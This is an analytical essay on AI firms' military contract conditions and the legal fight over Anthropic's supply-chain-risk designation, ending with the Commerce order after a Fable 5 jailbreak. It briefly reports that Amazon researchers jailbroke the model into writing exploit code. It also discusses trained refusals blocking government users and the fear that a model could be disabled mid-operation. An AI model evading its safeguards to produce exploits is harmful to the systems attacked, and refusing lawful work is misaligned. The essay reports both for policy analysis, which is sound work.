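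Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought OpenAI's contract at least appeared to offer some guarantee about domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract, and the unpublished clauses could weaken them.

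Google's case for signing is reasonable. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that the company said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. Google could also see from Anthropic's experience what might happen if it refused. It has still kept some limits on what it will build. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company can decline to build a particular weapon without asking the customer to accept any condition, but declining doesn't limit how the customer uses a general-purpose model the company has already sold.

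On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and says little else about terms. The Pentagon had fewer substitutes for Claude than the list suggests, because several of the eight mainly sell computing services or chips, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July. She requested the contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms.

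The Pentagon's alternatives to Anthropic kept improving after that. At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, and that the rest would move by the end of the month. He also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, but a supplier that now wanted to introduce a condition would still be negotiating with a customer that was already using several alternatives.

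### Did OpenAI's request for equal terms help Anthropic?

When OpenAI announced its agreement, it said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI laboratory and to try to settle with Anthropic. It had also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

The request could have helped Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. If officials had conceded that a supplier may set such limits, Anthropic had grounds to ask for the same. A standard industry-wide contract might also have let Amodei and Hegseth settle without either appearing to give in.

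However, Anthropic may already have turned down something similar. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* cites a person familiar with the talks who said the Pentagon's offer included some language Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic thought the offer still let the department set the restrictions aside whenever the department judged that necessary. If Lewin was right, being offered the same terms as its rivals did not help Anthropic.

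The drafts may have differed, though, because the Pentagon seems to have treated purchased data differently in the two negotiations. Warren asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon hadn't offered Anthropic in February.

OpenAI asked for equal terms but didn't make them a condition of signing. It could have offered to sign once the Pentagon withdrew the threatened designation, or once Anthropic was offered the same contract. That would have left the Pentagon with Grok as its only unrestricted model on classified networks, at least for a while. Instead, OpenAI signed within hours of the penalties and gave the Pentagon a much stronger replacement, which probably hurt Anthropic more than the request helped it.

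OpenAI's defence is that it wanted to calm the conflict, and that if it had also refused, the work might have gone to suppliers with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also didn't cause the penalties, which Trump and Hegseth had already announced. But officials had been speeding up their talks with OpenAI as they prepared to drop Anthropic, so they had good reason to expect a second supplier.

Two months after the request, Google signed an agreement that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, called "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. If he is right, the request did not secure OpenAI's protections as a minimum for Google.

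### Google from Project Maven to Gemini

Google had limited its own military work years before the Pentagon demanded anything of Anthropic. In 2018 it was a contractor on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

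Google's withdrawal may have delayed the Pentagon's work or lowered its quality, but it didn't end the use of AI in targeting. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone-footage work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The programme grew into the Maven Smart System, and the military later used Claude on that system.

The engineers' revolt had a larger effect on Google, which became wary of defence projects, and on its competitors. Eight years later, executives negotiating with the Pentagon still had reason to fear a similar revolt among their own engineers.

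In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website. That July, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each signed a Pentagon contract for AI prototypes worth up to $200 million. Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform opened in December. Google made the classified agreement after that launch and before June 2026. By that month the platform had 1.5 million daily users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

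Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons work, but the company dropped that pledge within seven years. It did so a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so the threat can't explain the decision. Rivals can't rely much on a pledge that a company can delete from a web page.

### What could hold a common line together

Employees can give a company more to lose by breaking ranks, because it may lose people it can't easily replace if it signs. In the model, this raises K. Employees of rival companies can also act together. The open letter from Google and OpenAI staff in early 2026 gathered nearly 900 signatures. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The group, which included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's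 competitiveness. They signed as individuals, so the brief committed neither employer to any condition.

This kind of pressure had some effect at OpenAI, which amended its surveillance clause within days. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

Employee pressure achieved much less at Google. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a campaign of several months inside the company. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that, according to one DeepMind researcher, senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon and had asked staff to trust them. More than 560 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a protest letter on the day Google signed. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that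 news of the deal broke within hours of the letter.

The protests continued after the signing. British DeepMind staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori left over the company's existing military contracts, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts under its AI principles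 and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns, according to 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews.

Laura Nolan, who left Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that staff now have less power because layoffs have made them easier to replace and companies hope AI may replace some engineers altogether. Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder. Timing probably mattered too. OpenAI's staff and customers objected while the wording could still change, but many at Google didn't know a contract was close, and some hadn't heard of it a week after it was signed.

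Shared published standards could help companies hold the same conditions, if the standards were specific. Google and OpenAI both say they oppose domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. A Google spokesperson called this a "private and public sector consensus". Yet their contracts differ on who controls the filters and on whether the limits bind the Pentagon. Companies can agree on a general limit and still undercut each other in their contract terms. A more useful standard would, for example, bar suppliers from permitting bulk analysis of Americans' location data or from agreeing to loosen their filters whenever a customer asks.

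Suppliers would also need to see whether the others were keeping to a common line. In principle they could sustain one as players do in a repeated game, each keeping to it as long as the others do. But the contracts are mostly secret, and a company that suspects its rivals have already accepted fewer conditions has little reason to insist on its own. By September The Intercept had obtained OpenAI's agreement for classified networks through a lawsuit, but none of the other suppliers' agreements.

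An industry body could collect and compare companies' terms, but the forum that OpenAI described in March isn't designed for this. The Pentagon planned to convene it as a working group of AI laboratories, cloud providers and its own officials. The group might settle technical questions about testing or privacy, but suppliers are unlikely to agree on what they will refuse to sell the Pentagon in a meeting that the Pentagon chairs.

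### The antitrust obstacle

Companies in an assurance game need to reassure one another, and American antitrust law limits how competitors may do that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification.

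Felstead wrote about an agreement to pause AI development, which would clearly restrict output. A shared ban on mass surveillance would be narrower, since the companies would still compete on price and quality and sell to the Pentagon. But they would be agreeing on a term of sale, and a judge might treat that as a joint refusal to supply part of what a customer wanted. Good motives may not be a legal defence. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

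The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise each other. If each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact is the riskiest arrangement, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties for defectors make an arrangement more likely to hold but also give a court evidence that an agreement exists.

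Companies may avoid such arrangements even when they could win in court. Felstead notes that a laboratory's lawyers must consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials choose not to. A cautious lawyer could easily advise an executive not to say "we will hold this line if the others do", which is what rivals in an assurance game need to hear.

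Felstead would like regulators to explain how they would judge collaboration on safety. He doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI laboratories, because he thinks the law is right to be sceptical of agreements among competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Guidance on safety research might not cover agreements on contract terms, however, and the federal government would be judging an arrangement aimed at one of its own departments.

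Felstead's cleanest solution for a pause is a statute, because companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring. The same reasoning applies to military conditions. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of Americans' purchased location data, every supplier would face the same limit, and none could win a contract by dropping it. No supplier would have to trust its rivals to keep the limit. In late April, when Google signed, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI.

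## May the US government punish a company for attaching conditions?

Without a statute that binds every supplier, a company that wants conditions has to ask for them itself, and it needs to know how the government may lawfully respond. Anthropic and the government agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Their lawsuits concern the penalties that went further. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, then formally found under two laws that the company was a supply-chain risk.

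The First Amendment limits the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. It gives contractors some protection when they speak on public matters, although courts weigh that protection against the government's needs as a customer. Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether an agency could end a contract purely to stop a company criticising the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, but Lin thought the answer was plainly no.

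### Two laws with the same name for the danger

Anthropic sued twice on March 9, 2026, because challenges to the two findings go to different courts. It challenged the Section 3252 finding, along with the Trump and Hegseth orders, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where Lin sits. It challenged the finding under the 2018 supply-chain act in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). Both laws use the term "supply chain risk" but define it differently. The table follows the California court's explanation of Section 3252 and the explanation of the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

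| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information technology and the data on it |
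| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps first | Consult procurement officials and explain the decision to committees of Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| What the agency can do | Exclude the supplier from work on those systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
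| Where the supplier can sue | A district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. Two years later, the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 act replaced "adversary" with "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company that has only disagreed with the Pentagon.

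Neither law supports Hegseth's order to contractors. Section 3252 doesn't even cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally while doing military work, so it couldn't stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin read the order literally, partly because Hegseth had never withdrawn it. She also noted that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

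### Lin's rulings against the penalties

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended all the measures before her. It restored the situation as of the morning of February 27. The order didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

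Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the penalties. For the third point, she relied on the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael complained that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and he treated the publicity as having increased the risk.

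The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties without the speech. It argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin didn't accept this, because Anthropic's two bans had been in place for two years while the Pentagon vetted the company, praised it and expanded its work. Nobody had raised a supply-chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute.

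Lin also declined to treat the government as an ordinary customer. A customer would end its contract, but the government shut Anthropic out of agencies with no military role and told private companies to avoid it. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company, a tactic that works by frightening other companies. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for governments acting as customers.

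Lin's second constitutional finding was that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before acting. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and together those losses entitle a company to notice and a chance to reply unless the matter is urgent. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in future model updates.

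Lin also found that Section 3252 didn't apply, because she read it as a law about "covert acts or hacks" and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government replied that a company angry enough to argue in public might secretly poison a future model. At a hearing in July, its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). But that would be equally true of a model from OpenAI or Google. Only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart, and Lin didn't think that asking questions or insisting on terms made a supplier an adversary.

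The Pentagon had also skipped steps. It told congressional committees in six identical letters that no less intrusive measure was available, but did not discuss any. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who had negotiated against Anthropic, did so instead, saying that a reorganisation had given his office the job. He produced the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext.

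Lin found that Anthropic hadn't proved one significant claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. She still held that agencies couldn't carry out the president's order, because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could give the same order for a legitimate reason.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings for the Pentagon

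The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the finding under the 2018 act while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly. From then on, Anthropic had Lin's protection under one statute, but the Pentagon excluded it under the other.

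Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May 19 hearing, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. The court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

Katsas's opinion gave three main reasons for finding a genuine security risk. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. And a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

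None of these reasons depends on Anthropic wishing the United States harm. On the majority's reading, the 2018 act covers a supplier whose product might fail the military because of the supplier's sincere and publicly stated principles. The wording gives this reading some support. Congress used "adversary" in the earlier law but "any person" in the later one, and "maliciously" applies only to adding an unwanted function, so a person can "manipulate" a product's design without malice.

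The military argument behind this is sensible, since a refusal in combat does the same damage whether the developer is a saboteur or a conscientious objector. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side, had criticised Lin's ruling on similar grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

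The evidence for the risk is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The refusals Lin examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude, not the version the military used. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the overseas operation. The majority allowed officials to act on their remaining uncertainty, while Lin asked for an articulable reason to expect sabotage. Much of the disagreement comes from how far each court trusted the Pentagon's predictions.

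The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It thought prompt notice after the decision and a fair opportunity to then contest it gave Anthropic enough process. On speech, it agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

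### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson concluded that the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. Only two of the three judges rejected that claim.

The text of the act provides a good argument for her conclusion. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, malicious functions and stolen data. Lawyers often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things similar to the items before it. Read more broadly, the phrase could cover nearly any design choice a customer dislikes. Suppose a company sells an agency a database that permanently records who searched for whom, and openly refuses to remove the feature. The design prevents officials from doing something they want to do, but few people would call it a supply-chain attack. Frazier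 (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

If Henderson is right, the Pentagon would have to use its ordinary procurement powers. It could still stop buying Claude. It could also try to suspend or debar Anthropic, which would keep the company out of most subcontracts too. But those procedures normally give a contractor notice and a hearing.

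On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that the 2018 act requires. The Pentagon's claim of urgency looks weak, since it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, although officials might answer that removing the model overnight would have been more dangerous.

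The petition was still pending in late November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

For now the two rulings can both stand, because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but it may not rely on Section 3252, the president's order to all agencies or Hegseth's order to contractors. Suppliers still don't know how much the 2018 act covers. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left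 contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

### Did the refusal or the publicity cause the penalties?

The two courts drew different conclusions from the same timeline. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The penalties came only after the talks broke down, so he concluded that the refusal had caused them. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions were old too and had caused no trouble until the argument became public, so she concluded that the publicity had caused the penalties.

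Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. The penalties followed a day later, so the timing can't establish which of the two prompted them.

Other evidence suggests that the refusal was the trigger. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth demanded a contract term, and the undisputed account doesn't show him asking Anthropic to stop talking to the press. OpenAI, which had accepted "all lawful purposes", suffered no penalty even though it announced its own red lines and said publicly that the government shouldn't designate Anthropic.

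The publicity explains why the penalties were so harsh better than a worry about software in weapons systems does. That worry doesn't explain why the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, announced that his agency was dropping Claude. It also doesn't explain why Michael, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, wrote that a deal was very close. Lin thought the government was negotiating with the company in private while punishing it in public.

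Anthropic would probably have escaped punishment if it had signed, and received a milder punishment if it had refused quietly. That would also explain some of the disagreement between the courts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which follows fairly naturally from a failed negotiation. Lin also reviewed the orders from Trump and Hegseth, which went much further and contained most of the insults. The courts also put the burden of proof on different parties. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that the speech had caused the exclusion.

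No company has tested the theory by quietly insisting on a condition until the Pentagon's deadline passed. Google left the drone-swarm contest in February without any known penalty, but it wasn't restricting a product that the military already relied on.

### What a company should expect when it sets conditions

If publicity brings on the penalty, a company may be able to keep its conditions by negotiating them in private. But it then can't use Schelling's method of making a refusal believable, which requires an audience. It also gives up much of its First Amendment protection. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations as protected speech too, but most of her evidence of retaliation was officials complaining about the press. A company that refused privately and received the same designation would have to rely mainly on the statutes and its right to a hearing.

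Staying quiet won't protect a company if it is being punished for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's January instruction put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so the Pentagon has already decided that the term is essential. Under the majority's ruling, a company that insists on a restriction can lose its Pentagon work and its place as a subcontractor, however politely it negotiates. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the petition's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

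That risk has limits. The majority was concerned with a product that agencies and contractors had already integrated into their systems, so the same case would be harder to make against a company that declined the work before anyone depended on it. The Pentagon must also make a written finding about a risk to information technology, and a disagreement about price or delivery dates wouldn't normally create such a risk.

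How a company enforces its conditions also matters. The majority gave much weight to restrictions trained into Claude, because they could make the model refuse mid-task. By that reasoning, if one of OpenAI's filters blocked an urgent lawful request, a less friendly Pentagon could cite the Anthropic decision against OpenAI. The majority thought Anthropic's two contractual bans also contributed to the uncertainty, although a purely contractual ban should look less dangerous because it can't stop the model from answering.

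The most useful protection may be the limit on the size of the penalty. In the simple model of a conditional offer, a larger penalty made the offer much harder to justify. If both rulings survive, the Pentagon can stop doing business with a company that refuses, but it can't order contractors to drop the company for unrelated work because it refused. A government can still do a lot of damage before a judge intervenes. Although Lin moved quickly, Hegseth's order to contractors was in effect for almost four weeks.

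### Would accepting the clause have ended the threat?

The government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. Lin thought they had therefore conceded that signing on February 27 wouldn't have spared Anthropic.

Her inference is reasonable but not certain. The government's lawyers may have meant only that a contract couldn't repair trust once it was lost, and signing on February 27 might have preserved it. In the same case, they argued that Anthropic's refusal, not its speech, had led to the designation, which suggests that accepting would have prevented it. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, but the lawyers had a reason to make both. Describing Anthropic as inherently untrustworthy made the designation look like a security measure, and blaming the refusal answered the charge of retaliation.

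The D.C. Circuit's decision contains a similar tension. In ruling on speech, the court treated Anthropic's refusal to sign the clause as the cause of its exclusion. But one of its main reasons for finding a security risk was that Anthropic trains values and restrictions into Claude, and signing the clause wouldn't have removed them from the models already in use.

A threat works only if giving in makes the target safer. The model shows how quickly that advantage can disappear. For a company with K = 14, complying was worth −4 and being punished −6, so it would give in. If the government punished it anyway, the company would suffer the penalty and lose its credibility as well, for a total of −20. Let x be the chance of that happening. Complying is then worth

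−4(1 − x) − 20x = −4 − 16x,

which is better than −6 only if x is below 12.5%. A company with K = 6 would keep complying until x reached 62.5%. So if officials leave any serious doubt about whether compliance will protect a company, the ones they lose first are those with the most credibility at stake, which are the safety-focused companies they are trying to move.

OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers that signed have not been designated, so they have reason to think x is small for them. Anthropic had less reason to think so in February, because it had several other quarrels with the administration. If the Pentagon wanted its threat to work on such a company, it could have promised in writing not to base a designation on anything it already knew. Officials might refuse to sign that, since evidence of tampering could turn up later. They could at least promise notice and a chance to reply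 before any finding, which the 2018 act already requires when there is no emergency.

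## What room is left when the demand is a binding order?

Anthropic could lawfully turn down the Pentagon's contract clause, but a company has to obey a binding order whether or not the government accepts its limits. It can still influence how far the order reaches, how long it lasts and what would get it lifted. It has several lawful ways to try:

- Check the legal basis. An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, and officials in a hurry may rely on a law that doesn't cover what they want.
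- Read the order narrowly. If an order concerns one model or one group of users, the company can leave the rest of its business alone.
- Comply under protest. Officials then can't treat the company's obedience as agreement.
- Disclose what the law allows. Customers, legislators and journalists can only object to an order they know about.
- Sue. The company usually has to obey while the case continues, unless a judge suspends the order.
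- Offer a substitute. Officials typically want a result, and the company may know a less harmful way to produce it.
- Design the product so that the company can't comply. It has to do this before the order arrives. For example, a company that doesn't hold the keys to its customers' encrypted files can't hand over readable copies.

Yahoo and Apple had tried all of these by 2025, in disputes over their customers' private data.

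### What Yahoo and Apple gained by resisting

Yahoo fought its case in secret. The Protect America Act of 2007 let US officials order communications companies to help with surveillance of people believed to be abroad, without a judge approving each target. Yahoo received its orders late that year and refused, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose proceedings are closed, and won in April 2008. Yahoo appealed but failed to get the ruling suspended in the meantime, and the government sought fines of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo began complying in May, and the appeals court ruled against it in August.

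The lawsuit delayed the surveillance by about six months but didn't change its terms. The one lasting gain was that the appeals court let Yahoo argue for its customers' constitutional rights, which may help other companies. Yahoo also couldn't rally public support. The appeals court released a censored opinion in 2009 that didn't name Yahoo, and it couldn't identify itself as the company in the case until 2013.

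Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI was public. After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode by computer, without delays and without the phone erasing itself after ten wrong guesses. She allowed Apple to propose another technical method, subject to the government's agreement, or to object within five business days that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

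Apple objected in time, so it wasn't defying the court. It argued that the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work, couldn't force a company to create a product it considered dangerous. It also argued that code is speech and that the government can't compel speech. The day before the hearing, the Justice Department said an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and it soon dropped the case.

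Apple never wrote the software, but it didn't win a ruling on its arguments in that case. The delay worked because the FBI could get the data from somebody else. Apple had changed its phones in 2014 so that it could no longer extract data from a locked one, but this helped only partly because it could still write software that weakened the lock.

In Britain, Apple removed the feature that a government order targeted. The feature, Advanced Data Protection, encrypts most of a customer's iCloud backup with keys that Apple doesn't hold. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had secretly ordered Apple to create a way into such data, including that of users outside Britain. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints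 about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

American pressure seems to have helped more than the lawsuit. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported a new order covering only British users, and Apple said it still couldn't offer the feature in the United Kingdom. So foreign users seem to have escaped the demand, but British users lost the protection. An American AI company that receives an order from Washington can't count on help from a foreign government with that much influence.

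### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

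Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other laboratories. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

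The two sides describe those talks differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety and called the order a reluctant last resort. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

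Later evidence partly supports each account. Anthropic blocked the technique within three weeks, so officials had asked for something it could do. But Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

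The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Gizmodo reported that he didn't mention cybersecurity and that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. The title of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* indicates that the department backed the order with a threat of prosecution.

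The order's wording allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone and left its other models running. This technical limit widened the order's effect, whereas Apple's inability to read its customers' data had protected them. A developer that could verify nationality, at least for its business customers, might have been able to comply more narrowly, but it would have had to collect more personal information from them.

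### Was the order lawful?

Commerce had often used "is informed" letters like this one to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends them to chip companies about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

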